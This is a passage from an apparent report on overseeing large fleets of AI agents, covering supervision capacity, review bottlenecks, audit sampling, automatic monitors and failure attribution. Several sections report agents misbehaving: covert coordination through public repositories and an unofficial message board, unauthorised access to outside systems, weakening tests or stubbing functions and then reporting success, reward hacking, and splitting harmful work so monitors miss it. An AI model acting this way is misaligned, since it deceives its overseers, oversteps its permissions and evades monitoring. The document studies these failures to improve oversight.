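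People can exploit this weakness. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a hacking group had used Claude for espionage by dividing the campaign into tasks that looked harmless. According to Anderson, one agent split up the work and others carried it out. An agent that would have refused the whole plan might not have detected a problem with its own part.

### Newer models, mixed models and separate contexts

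Some of these failures are becoming rarer. Mythos 5 reached a truce in almost every conflict and did far better than other models on the hidden-profile task. Shen and colleagues repeated their experiments with Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model than Opus 4.1:

| Task | Teams' shortfall in ethics score, Opus 4.1 | Teams' shortfall, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
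| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

On the news task, the newer model behaved better both alone and in teams, so the gap between single agents and teams stayed the same. Two OpenAI models also showed no general gap. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in teams, and GPT-5 mini often couldn't follow the instructions for working in a team. Whether a team behaves worse than a single agent depends on the model and the task, and a company can only find out by testing the team.

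Agents that are better at reaching agreement may also cooperate when they shouldn't. The same ability that helps three agents end a conflict could help a thousand agents cheat on a test. Anderson reports that in a UK government test of Mythos 5, agents in separate runs coordinated through public code repositories.

Mixing models should reduce correlated failures. If a fleet of 1,000 agents is split equally among five models, and errors have a correlation of 0.1 between copies of the same model and none between different models, the fleet has the equivalent of about 48 independent opinions, compared with 9.9 if every agent used the same model. If different models have a correlation of 0.05, perhaps because they learned from much of the same text, the number is still about 16. In both cases, using five models adds more independent opinions than using ten times as many copies of one, though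 agents in a mixed fleet might find it harder to agree on conventions.

Giving agents separate contexts helps too, because it stops one agent's mistake from reaching all the others. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in its experiments, since they will have different histories and run on different companies' models. But separate contexts also create hidden profiles. A fleet can get some of the benefits of both shared and separate contexts by starting workers from the same decisions, so that their parts fit together, and showing reviewers on another model only the original requirements and the finished work. These reviewers might notice a wrong shared decision that copies of the workers would probably miss.

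## How many agents one person can supervise

The number of agents one person can supervise depends on how much attention each agent needs. The person who decides whether a fleet's work is acceptable has perhaps eight working hours a day. Looking at each of 1,000 agents once for five minutes takes 83 hours, or more than two working weeks, and many of the agents will have finished and no longer exist by then. Researchers tried to measure this number for employees, and later for robots, long before fleets of AI agents existed.

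### Counting relationships

V. A. Graicunas, a management consultant in Paris, argued in 1933 that managers underestimate their burden because they count only their subordinates. *Papers on the Science of Administration* (Gulick, Urwick and colleagues, 1937) reprinted the argument. Suppose Tom manages Dick and Harry. Tom has two direct relationships, one with each of them alone. What Dick thinks of Harry and what Harry thinks of Dick are two cross relationships. Tom also deals with Dick while Harry is present, and with Harry while Dick is present. Graicunas counted these as two group relationships, because people behave differently around others.

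A manager with *n* subordinates has *n* direct relationships and *n*(*n* − 1) cross relationships. There are also *n*(2^(*n*−1) − 1) group relationships, since each subordinate can appear with any combination of the others. The total is

n(2^(n−1) + n − 1)

The number of relationships is 100 for five subordinates and 5,210 for ten. Hiring a fifth subordinate raises it from 44 to 100, so it more than doubles while the staff grows by a quarter. Graicunas concluded that a manager should have at most five direct subordinates, and probably only four.

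By the same formula, the number of relationships for someone in charge of 1,000 agents would be 304 digits long. The count is clearly a poor measure of work, because few of the relationships matter. With ten subordinates, 5,110 of the 5,210 are group relationships, and most of those groups will never meet. Graicunas admitted that there was no way to weigh one kind of relationship against another, and made an exception for subordinates whose work doesn't overlap. A British general in the First World War had six direct subordinates, but three of them led infantry brigades that had no regular dealings with each other. *V.A. Graicunas and the Span of Control* (1974) points out that the limit doesn't apply to workers on repetitive jobs, because much of their supervision can be done by checking output figures. Nickols (2011), in *The Span of Control and the Formulas of V.A. Graicunas*, regards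 the right number as a judgement call that depends partly on how much the subordinates have to interact.

One person can supervise more agents when their work doesn't overlap, and this is the most useful point in the argument for fleets. Someone overseeing ten agents on separate files, each with its own tests, has little more than ten relationships to think about. If the agents keep making shared decisions among themselves, the overseer may also have to follow some of the 90 relationships between them, counting each agent's relationship with each of the other nine.

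### Counting minutes

Robot researchers measured attention in minutes instead. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, defined a robot's neglect time (NT) as how long a person can leave it alone, and used it as a measure of the robot's autonomy. If each intervention takes an interaction time of IT, the robot needs a share IT/(NT + IT) of the person's attention. Fan-out, the number of robots or agents one person can supervise without leaving any of them waiting, is one divided by that share:

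FO = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

If each agent can work alone for 55 minutes (the neglect time) and then needs five minutes of a person's attention (the interaction time), one person can supervise 12 agents (the fan-out), because there is time to help the other 11 while one works alone. Doubling the neglect time to 110 minutes raises the fan-out to 23, and so does halving the interaction time. A clear summary of an agent's work may therefore help as much as a more capable agent. To supervise 1,000 agents with five-minute interventions, a person would need agents that can work alone for about 83 hours.

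Neglect time is easy to overestimate because an agent can keep working long after its work stops being good enough. In robot research, neglect time ends when performance falls below an acceptable level, even if the robot is still running. In Cursor's week-long browser run, someone who looked at the design of the early version might have noticed that it couldn't grow into a full browser, so the neglect time may have been shorter than a week. Counting the whole week would imply that one person could supervise about 2,000 such fleets with five-minute interventions.

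Interaction time is hard to observe, since a person may spend a minute thinking about a robot before touching the controls. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead calculated it from measurements of how long a robot stays active and how many robots a person actually manages. Suppose robots stay active for ten minutes per instruction, and a person can keep five of them going. Each instruction must then take about two minutes of attention, even if the person uses the controls for only 20 seconds.

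*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) applied the same approach to whole teams. It treated a person's free time as what lets them supervise more robots, and examined how that time depends on the robots' autonomy and the design of the controls. Such work often assumes that the robots perform independent tasks. When robots have to coordinate, the person has to attend to that too, and so can supervise fewer robots.

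### Queues, switching and lapses of attention

The formula assumes that agents need help one at a time, at even intervals. In practice, three agents may get stuck in the same minute and then none for half an hour. The table assumes that both times vary randomly around the same averages of 55 and five minutes, and that agents wait in a queue when the person is busy.

| Agents | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait for help | Agents working at any moment |
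|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 48% | 3 minutes | 5.2 |
| 12 | 84% | 11 minutes | 9.3 |
| 24 | Almost 100% | 60 minutes | 11.0 |

With 12 agents, the person is idle 16% of the time, yet an agent that needs help waits 11 minutes on average. Doubling the fleet to 24 adds fewer than two working agents, because the rest are waiting for help.

Switching between agents also takes time. If the person needs three minutes to remember what an agent was doing before spending five minutes helping it, the interaction time is eight minutes and the fan-out falls from 12 to just under eight. Grouping similar agents might reduce the switching time, since the person would have less to recall.

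Supervisors also fail to notice when agents need attention. If it takes ten minutes on average to see that an agent has stopped, each agent loses ten minutes out of every 70, even when no other agent is in the queue. A harness can fix this by sending an alert when an agent stops, but that alert won't sound when an agent keeps working on the wrong thing. Such an agent never joins the queue, and a supervisor who spends the whole day answering requests has no time to look for it.

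### Required review holds up the whole project

If one person has to review every change, the review is a serial part of the project, and adding agents doesn't shorten it. Suppose a project consists of 1,000 changes, each of which takes an agent an hour to write and a person six minutes to review. One agent and one reviewer, working in turn, need 1,100 hours. A thousand agents can write all the changes in an hour, but the reviewer still needs 100 hours, or two and a half 40-hour weeks. By Amdahl's law, the speedup can't exceed 1,100/100, or 11.

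Reviewing changes as they arrive saves some time, but the project still takes at least 100 hours. Ten agents already produce changes as fast as this person can review them, so the other 990 only add to the backlog. Five reviewers could finish in 20 hours, but each would read only a fifth of the changes and might miss a conflict with a change that someone else approved.

Review causes longer delays when later work depends on it. If a project has ten design decisions in a row and a manager takes four working hours to answer each request, approval adds a working week to the critical path, even if the manager spends only ten minutes on each decision. The manager could save most of that week by answering sooner or by letting agents make the less important decisions themselves.

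### What happened when a company doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told each engineer to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged, within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The study compared how each developer's output changed after they adopted AI tools with how output changed among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same that month.

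Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers attribute a roughly 1.5-fold increase to developers' own use of AI. The rest of the rise came in early 2026 for everyone at once, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of it was due to AI. The median pull request also nearly doubled in size, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

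The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Applying these percentages to the growth in volume shows what happened for every 100 pull requests the company used to have:

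| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person commented | 39 | About 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | About 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | About 99 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. Pull requests labelled as written by AI took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review than others of similar size by the same author in the same month.

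The automated reviewers may have been good enough. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and bug fixes didn't become more common after AI-written changes. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and are a poor guide to how easy the code will be to maintain. They describe the company as an unusually favourable case, with unlimited spending on AI tools and many new projects, so others may gain less. Human review shrank a great deal over these months without any obvious drop in quality, but that doesn't show the missing reviews were unnecessary.

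Public projects show a similar pattern, but it started earlier. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how many pull requests in open-source AI code from 224 organisations received a formal review from a person other than the author. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI received one. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. Among people who operate fleets of agents, the rate was below 30%. The same group's rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so agents can explain at most part of the difference from other contributors.

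### Between writing code and releasing it

More code doesn't necessarily produce more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used records of over 100,000 GitHub developers and data on their AI use to compare developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Commits rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code, 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and 180% once they had autonomous ones. However, developers using AI started only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases, according to a summary by MIT Sloan. App stores received moderately more new apps, but overall app use didn't increase.

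Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still have to do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one hardly makes up for a lack of the other. In a standard economic formula, with AI effort *A* and human effort *H* equally important at the start, this elasticity gives

output = ((A^(−3) + H^(−3))/2)^(−1/3)

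If *A* and *H* both start at 1, doubling *A* raises output by 21%, and no amount of AI effort raises it by more than 26%. The equal starting weights are only an illustration. The estimate also describes how people worked at the time, and the limit would rise if they handed over more of the reviewing and deciding. Some of the human work may not be supervision, such as choosing what to build and finding people who want it.

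Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that some parts of AI research are becoming automated but that people remain involved. Automating only some of the work may save people little time. Suppose engineers still have to help with 90% of code changes and spend as long on each as before. Leaving the other 10% entirely to agents lets each engineer handle only about 11% more changes. The time engineers spend on each change can matter more, since helping with one could take ten seconds or an afternoon.

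OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August, its researchers' agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days, or about 25 hours, for each day a person worked. That is roughly three agents running during office hours, or one running day and night. This average includes light users and reflects how much people chose to use agents, not how many they could manage. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, which suggests that most agents could not yet be left alone for a whole task of that length.

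### Approving, watching and auditing

A person can supervise agents by approving each action before it happens, by watching and interrupting when something looks wrong, or by setting goals and later auditing a sample of the results.

| Role | What a person can catch | What a person is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | A dangerous action before it does any harm | A harmful plan made up of steps that each look harmless |
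| Watching and interrupting | Agents that repeat errors, block each other or spend too much | Quiet mistakes, and damage that takes only seconds |
| Setting goals and auditing samples | A badly chosen goal, and mistakes that many agents make | Rare mistakes, and harm that has already happened |

One person cannot approve every action in a large fleet. Cursor's browser agents made ten million tool calls in a week, by Lin's count. Spending five seconds approving each one would take nearly 14,000 hours, or about seven years of full-time work. Approval is practical only for the few actions that are both dangerous and hard to undo, such as deleting a database or sending money. Asking too often may also make each approval less meaningful, because people start saying yes out of habit. The rise in approvals without comment in the study of 802 developers might reflect such a habit, although a quick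 approval can also mean that the change was simple.

People can monitor a large fleet more effectively than its volume of activity suggests, because agents tend to have the same problems. Lin kept a timestamped record of every message, action and command output so that people could replay a session, and major problems usually recurred across many agents. In one case, too many agents were running the same version-control command at once, and an AI tool helped find the cause by comparing the records with the agents' instructions. A person can discover a fault like this from a handful of records, but could easily miss a fault in one agent's work.

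A person who sets a fleet's goals influences every agent with a few sentences. Lin found that asking agents to "generate many tasks" produced only a few, while asking for 20 to 100 made them far more ambitious. Agents told to write a browser from scratch still used some outside code they could have written themselves. Someone noticed this in the results, and the instructions for a later run listed the libraries agents must not use. Such audits can correct the next run, but only after the first has used up its budget.

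### What a sample can find

Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 changes, 20 of them harmful, and a person reviews a random 1%. Each harmful change has a 99% chance of being left out of the sample, so a reviewer who recognises every harmful change they see has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99^20) of finding at least one. If the reviewer recognises only half of them, the chance falls below 10%.

| Random changes reviewed | Chance of finding at least one of the 20 |
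|---|---|
| 100 | 18% |
| 341 | 50% |
| 1,391 | 95% |

At ten minutes each, 1,391 reviews would take 232 hours, or nearly six working weeks. To have a 95% chance of finding all 20 harmful changes, rather than at least one, the reviewer would have to read all but about 26 of the 10,000 changes.

The odds of finding a harmful change improve a lot if the reviewer knows where to look. Suppose 1,000 of the changes affect passwords or payments, and these include 15 of the 20 harmful ones. Reviewing 100 changes picked at random from this group gives a 79% chance of finding at least one harmful change, with no more work than before. Automatic monitors can select changes this way across a whole fleet. Part of the sample should still come from the other changes, because the reviewer may be wrong about which changes are risky, and an agent that knows where people look could put a harmful change somewhere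 else.

Finding one harmful change is also a reason to search for more. If a reviewer discovers that an agent has misread the rule for refunds, other agents with the same instructions have probably misread it too. The reviewer can then search for every place that uses the rule, and may find mistakes that were not in the sample.

### Overseeing only the top planner

A tree of planners may let one person oversee a large fleet while directly supervising only one agent. The person sets a goal for the top planner and reads its reports, and planners supervise all the other agents. The person therefore depends on those reports being accurate and complete.

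No report from the top of a large fleet can be complete. Suppose about 900 workers each write a 300-word report, and planners condense these 270,000 words into one 300-word summary for the person supervising the fleet. The planners have to leave almost everything out. Now suppose one worker has found a serious problem. If the worker has a 90% chance of mentioning it, and each of the three planners between the worker and the person has a 90% chance of passing it on, the person has only a 66% chance of hearing about it.

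Cursor's design addresses part of this problem by requiring workers to report concerns and any departures from the plan. A planner that has finished its own work still receives new reports and can act on them. This helped the browser fleet keep going, but Lin gives no figures on how often the reports were accurate. The top planner also gets no information on which agents pick up its tasks, or whether any do, so a person who wants to find out which agent did what has to check other records.

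Agents may not always report honestly. Cursor's earlier agents claimed success too soon. When some of Bun's agents used empty functions to make the code compile, a report that everything compiled would have been true but misleading. Agents may also fail to mention a decisive fact, as many did in the hidden-profile experiments. These cases show that a false impression can come from an exaggeration, a badly chosen measure of success or an honest omission. They don't show how often a modern planner misleads the person it reports to.

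A person can test the reports without reading all of them by picking 20 workers at random and comparing each one's report with the code it wrote. If a tenth of reports are seriously wrong and the person can recognise the errors, they have an 88% chance of finding at least one. It is also worth checking whether the concerns in those 20 reports reached the top. Because the sample stays the same size, the check takes no longer with 10,000 agents than with 100. However, it is unlikely to find a problem that only one agent knows about.

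## Automatic monitoring of a whole fleet

A person can read only a small sample of what a large fleet does, but an automatic monitor can check all of it. The monitor might be a few lines of code that look for forbidden commands, a classifier (a model that labels its input, here as safe or unsafe), or another agent that reads the work and looks for problems. Each can detect a problem only if it shows in the text the monitor receives, so what a monitor can catch depends heavily on how much of the fleet's record it receives at once.

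### Actions, agents and the fleet

Monitoring a single action means checking one command, file edit or message, perhaps with the few steps before it. This works for actions that are dangerous regardless of why an agent takes them, such as deleting a customer database, and it can be fast enough to block them.

Monitoring an agent's whole record means reading everything from the task it received to its final report. Suppose an agent's code keeps failing a test, so at noon the agent makes the test easier, and at three o'clock it reports that all the tests pass. The report is true, and agents often have good reasons to change tests, so neither event looks suspicious alone. A monitor can tell why the agent changed the test only by reading the whole record.

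Monitoring the fleet means examining the combined record of all the agents, along with their messages, shared files and code changes. Suppose a public archive allows each user 20 downloads a minute, and 1,000 agents each make ten a minute. Every agent is within the limit, but the archive gets 10,000 requests a minute. Even the most careful reading of any one agent's record would miss this, but a simple count of the fleet's requests would reveal it.

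The purpose of agents' work can also be clear only when their records are read together. Suppose four agents help to organise a surprise party for Maria, who is retiring. One reserves a room above a restaurant for Friday evening, another has a cake sent there, a third prints some old photographs of Maria, and a fourth looks up when her train arrives on Friday. Each record describes an ordinary errand and doesn't mention a party, but someone who read all four would probably guess that one was being planned.

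If a planner handed out the errands, its record probably mentions the party, and a monitor could find the purpose there. If a person divided the errands beforehand and gave each agent one in a separate session, no agent's record contains the purpose. Anderson reports that people have exploited this to get harmful work done in pieces that looked harmless. As far as Anderson knew in August 2026, every monitoring method in use examined agents one at a time.

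### Where agents leave a record

The way a fleet divides its work determines which exchanges between agents are recorded, and where. A gateway, a program that every request passes through, can record who asked for what and when, but not what an agent does between requests. A shared database holds the notes agents chose to write. Version control shows what each agent changed but rarely why, while a handoff report gives the agent's own account of its reasons, which may be wrong. A monitor can learn more by comparing two of these records than by reading either alone. If a worker reports that it fixed the sorting rules but version control shows that it deleted the test for them, the monitor should raise an alarm.

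Private messages are the hardest to follow. Suppose 1,000 agents each write 70,000 tokens an hour, roughly the average in Anthropic's 1,000-agent run. On a shared board or in private messages, each agent sends ten 100-token notes an hour. In a planner tree, each agent instead receives one 400-token assignment and returns one 400-token report.

| Structure | What goes on record | What a monitor must read each hour to follow the exchanges |
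|---|---|---|
| Planner tree | An assignment and a report for every task | 800,000 tokens, sorted by planner |
| Shared board | Every note, in order, in one place | One million tokens in a single stream |
| Peer-to-peer messages | Each message, in the histories of its sender and recipient | 70 million tokens across 1,000 histories, unless the harness keeps copies of the messages |

A monitor has the least to read in a planner tree, and the assignments show what each agent is supposed to be doing. A worker assigned to draw charts has no reason to open the payroll files, even if another worker does. But the reports are short and leave a lot out. The workers in Lin's browser fleet also knew nothing about the larger system, so they could not explain in their reports what their pieces were for. A monitor would have to get that from the planners.

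A message board records agents' discussions in more detail, but only if the agents use it. A monitor that read only the official channels would have missed the message board that OpenAI's agents set up before the Hugging Face attack. Agents may pass messages through any place where one can write and another can read.

Removing a bottleneck can also remove a place to observe the work. Lin's integrator delayed the browser fleet, but it was also meant to check quality across the whole project. A monitor that read copies of merged changes would have kept some of that overview without making agents wait, but it would have found some problems only after they were in the shared code.

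### Safeguards in the 1,000-agent run

Lin ran each fleet on one large computer, which made the whole system's behaviour easier to observe. Anthropic's 1,000-agent Fermat fleet was too big for one computer. As Martin describes, each agent worked in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, with no internet access. The sandbox connected to the outside only through a gateway, which passed requests to the Claude model, the code repository and the shared database, so anything one agent sent to another had to go through the gateway.

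Anthropic added two kinds of monitoring. A classifier checked every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) and every file edit before it took effect. Checking the edits matters because a command may just run a program that the agent wrote earlier. A separate monitor reviewed each of the fleet's actions afterwards.

These safeguards make up for some of each other's weaknesses. The sandbox can block a harmful action without recognising it, since an agent without internet access can't reach another company's server, whatever it intends. The classifier can stop an action inside the sandbox but has to decide quickly, while the later review has more time but can't undo what has already happened. In this project, catching a harmful action late would probably have mattered little, because the agents produced only proofs and notes, and the proof checker rejected any false proof.

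Martin calls the run a toy experiment and suggests it shows that fleets can achieve ambitious goals within carefully designed safety boundaries. That seems right for work that needs nothing from outside. A fleet that answers customers or books hotels needs internet access, so its safety depends much more on the monitors' accuracy.

A similar classifier in Claude Code gives an idea of how accurate such monitoring might be. In one mode, it approves or blocks commands in place of the user. According to the news site Forkast, it blocked about 0.4% of harmless commands and let through about 17% of "overeager" actions, which go further than the user wanted. It isn't clear that people do better. Users approved about 93% of the requests they saw, but some of those approvals were surely correct, so the figure doesn't measure how many bad actions they let through.

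### Ten thousand false alarms

Even a small error rate produces many false alarms in a large fleet. Suppose a fleet takes 10 million actions, as many as Lin's browser fleet took in a week, and 100 of them are harmful. Suppose also that a monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It raises 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. One person spending five minutes on each alarm would need 841 hours, or 21 working weeks, to review them all.

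A second stage can sort these alarms before a person reviews them. Suppose a stronger model examines each flagged action together with the agent's earlier work, and confirms 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones.

| | Harmful actions found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Time for a person at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 841 hours |
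| Two stages | 81 | 100 | 45% | 15 hours |

The drawback is that the second stage dismissed nine harmful actions that the first stage caught. The second stage adds little computing. If the first stage reads 500 tokens per action, it reads 5 billion in total. The second stage might read 50,000 tokens per alarm, but with only about 10,000 alarms, that comes to 500 million. Reading every action that thoroughly would take 500 billion.

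The assumption that the second stage dismisses 99% of false alarms is probably optimistic. The harmless actions that reach it are the ones the first stage rated most suspicious, and a similar model may flag them for the same reasons. If the second stage confirmed 20% of them instead of 1%, a person would have about 2,000 false alarms to review, which is more than four weeks of work.

Alarms also become more useful when a monitor adds them up for each agent. Suppose 500 agents took 20,000 actions each, and five of these agents took all the harmful ones. A typical agent would have 20 false alarms. Each of the five would also have about 18 true alarms, for a total of about 38. Only about one harmless agent in 5,000 would reach that total by chance. A person who read the records of the few agents with the most alarms would probably find most of the five. In practice, some tasks set off more false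 alarms than others, so it would be fairer to compare agents that do similar work. Adding up alarms wouldn't help if 100 different agents had each taken one harmful action.

Running a slow check before every action would slow the whole fleet. If each agent takes 20,000 actions in a week, a half-second check before each one delays an agent by less than three hours in total, while a ten-second check delays it by 56 hours, a third of the week. It therefore makes sense to run a quick check before every action and save the slow one for flagged actions, such as deleting a database, or for review afterwards.

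### A search through 481 million transcripts

Anthropic searched in two stages for cases in which its models had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude's test instructions described its environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

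A scan of about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) found three of the incidents. Anthropic had used agents to identify which transcripts to scan, but they left out a set in which the model also had internet access. The fourth incident was in that set, so even a perfect monitor would have missed it.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. The first stage checked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those, found the four known incidents again, and found no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test, since a scan that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

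### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system for the agents the company uses and tests internally. The system covers every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training in which a model earns rewards for good results) of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The July tests that led to the Hugging Face attack lacked this coverage.

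OpenAI numbers the automatic layers from zero:

- Layer 0 consists of activation probes, small classifiers that work from the signals inside a model as it runs, not from the text it writes.
- Layer 1 is a model that reviews agents' behaviour.
- Layer 2 is an agent that investigates.
- Layer 3 is an automated investigation.

People respond to what the layers find, with the aim of intervening before an incident gets worse.

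Monitoring can start with probes, which need little extra compute because the model produces its internal signals anyway. They can also detect misbehaviour that an agent doesn't mention. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to achieve. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, built probes that detect this signal while the model is running.

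*AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of research papers from January 2026, describes similar systems from Anthropic and Google DeepMind that use probes first and pass suspicious cases to a language model. Both systems look for misuse by users, so they provide little evidence about whether an agent could learn during training to avoid setting off a probe. Google DeepMind also found that some known tricks for getting around safeguards still worked more than 1% of the time against every method it tried.

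OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current activity, and has people try to defeat the system. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes one such test by outsiders, which found weaknesses in the system used up to July 21, before these later changes.

Training agents against a monitor can also make them harder to monitor. Anderson warns that if a bad behaviour earns a high reward in training, adding a model that penalises it may teach agents to hide the behaviour instead of giving it up. OpenAI likewise treats it as a separate problem to monitor agents without encouraging them to hide or evade. A company can reduce the pressure to hide by keeping alarms out of the training rewards, but it must then correct the behaviour another way, for instance by changing the tasks that reward it.

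### Should a model monitor itself?

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that monitors are now the main form of oversight for agents inside AI companies, which often build them from their own internal models. Anderson argues that a monitor should always be a different model from the agents it watches, ideally from a different model family. If something in the context leads one agent to misbehave, other copies of the same model are likely to misbehave too, including the monitor if it runs on that model.

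There is still a good case for asking a model about its own work. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking it to assess whether the conversation is safe. Claude states whether the request might be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should look at it. On Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations.

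Self-assessment takes little compute because the model has already processed the conversation and only has to read the short instruction. A separate monitor would have to read a 200,000-token history from the beginning. The model assessing the work is also as capable as the one that did it, whereas a small separate monitor might not understand what an advanced agent was doing. Zhang and colleagues report that the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed, so it does more than imitate the stronger classifier.

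These results are about users who ask for harmful things. The model may have no reason to mislead anyone there, and it often has the most information about what the user wants. The results are much weaker evidence about an agent that is itself misbehaving. For example, it would have been unwise to rely on the agents that attacked Hugging Face to report their own cheating. An honest agent can also repeat its mistakes. If it wrongly counts refunds as income, it will probably do so again when someone asks it to check.

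Using another company's model as the monitor avoids more of these shared mistakes, but a developer may not want to send confidential records to a competitor, and the developer's newest internal model may be more capable than any it can buy. A sensible compromise is to use self-assessment on everything, since it costs so little, and have a model from a different family examine the flagged cases and a random sample of the rest. Without the random sample, an agent could avoid the outside model by reporting that all was well.

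### Reading a fleet's whole record

No single model can read the full record of a large fleet at once. Anthropic's 1,000 agents wrote about two billion tokens, enough to fill a million-token context 2,000 times. Even one agent's share, two million tokens on average, is twice that limit. These figures exclude the files and error messages the agents read.

Many copies of a model, working in parallel, can read the record fast enough to be practical. METR's investigators had to go through the agents' own records of the Hugging Face attack and about 1.2 million fragments of files from the message board. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that OpenAI raised the investigators' limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The analysis cost roughly $400,000. At the higher rate, one pass through everything the 1,000 Fermat agents wrote would take five minutes,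 and one pass through the 130 billion tokens of the Navier–Stokes effort would take about five and a half hours.

Splitting the record among readers brings back the original difficulty, though. If one reader gets the errand about the cake and another gets the errand about the train, neither has any reason to think of a party. The readers could send summaries to a single model, and 1,000 summaries of 500 tokens each would fit in its context. But each reader has to decide what to leave out before anyone knows which details matter, and a summary would probably omit a detail like the time of a train.

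Comparing full records in small groups isn't a solution either, because 1,000 agents can form about 166 million groups of three. A more promising method is for readers to list the people, places, files and accounts in each record, so that a program can find records that have something in common. The restaurant would link the room to the cake, Maria would link the photographs to the train, and Friday would link the train to the room. A monitor could then read those four records together in full. The method would also link many unrelated records, since plenty of agents might have business on a Friday, so its alarms would need a second stage of checking, like any others.

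## Who is accountable for what a fleet does

A monitor that links several agents' records can show what a fleet did, but people still have to decide who is accountable for it. When something goes wrong, they may want to know which step caused the failure, who had a duty to prevent it, or who must answer for it and pay. These questions often have different answers. For example, an agent can cause a failure, but only people and companies can pay for it, because an agent has no money and nobody can sue it.

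Suppose Dana runs a small service that stores customers' photographs, and she asks a fleet to cut storage costs by a third. The planner tells a worker to remove files nobody needs. The worker finds a folder nobody has opened for two years and writes a command to delete it. A reviewer agent confirms that the command works and would free enough space, and approves it. The command deletes 40,000 family photographs that had no backup, although Dana had approved only the goal of cutting costs.

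### Finding the step that caused a failure

Failure attribution means finding which agent and which step caused a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the cause as the earliest decisive error in a failed run. An agent's mistake is a decisive error if replacing it with a correct action, and letting the later actions adjust, would have made the run succeed.

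The Who&When dataset contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems of agents. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the errors, or nearly half an hour per run, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels. On the same runs, language models identified the agent at fault with 53.5% accuracy at best, and the step where the error occurred with only 14.2%.

Results have improved a lot since then. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), a model traced how information passed from step to step, picked out at most four suspicious steps, and then judged which correction would have saved the run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked newer models directly, without this analysis. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is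 a harder test built from 1,140 failed runs that averaged 156 steps.

| Failed runs | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short | Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| | Liao and colleagues' method | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| | GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | 65.1% | 52.4% |
| Who&When, longer | Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| | Liao and colleagues' method | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | 78.6% | 39.3% |
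| LongRCA Bench | Zhang, Feng and colleagues' method | 51.1% | 24.1% |

The figures for models asked directly are rough. They appear to come from test sets of only 63 short and 28 longer runs, so one more correct answer on a longer run would add 3.6 percentage points. The 51.1% in the last row is only 10.8 points above the 40.3% that always naming the role most often at fault in each type of task would score.

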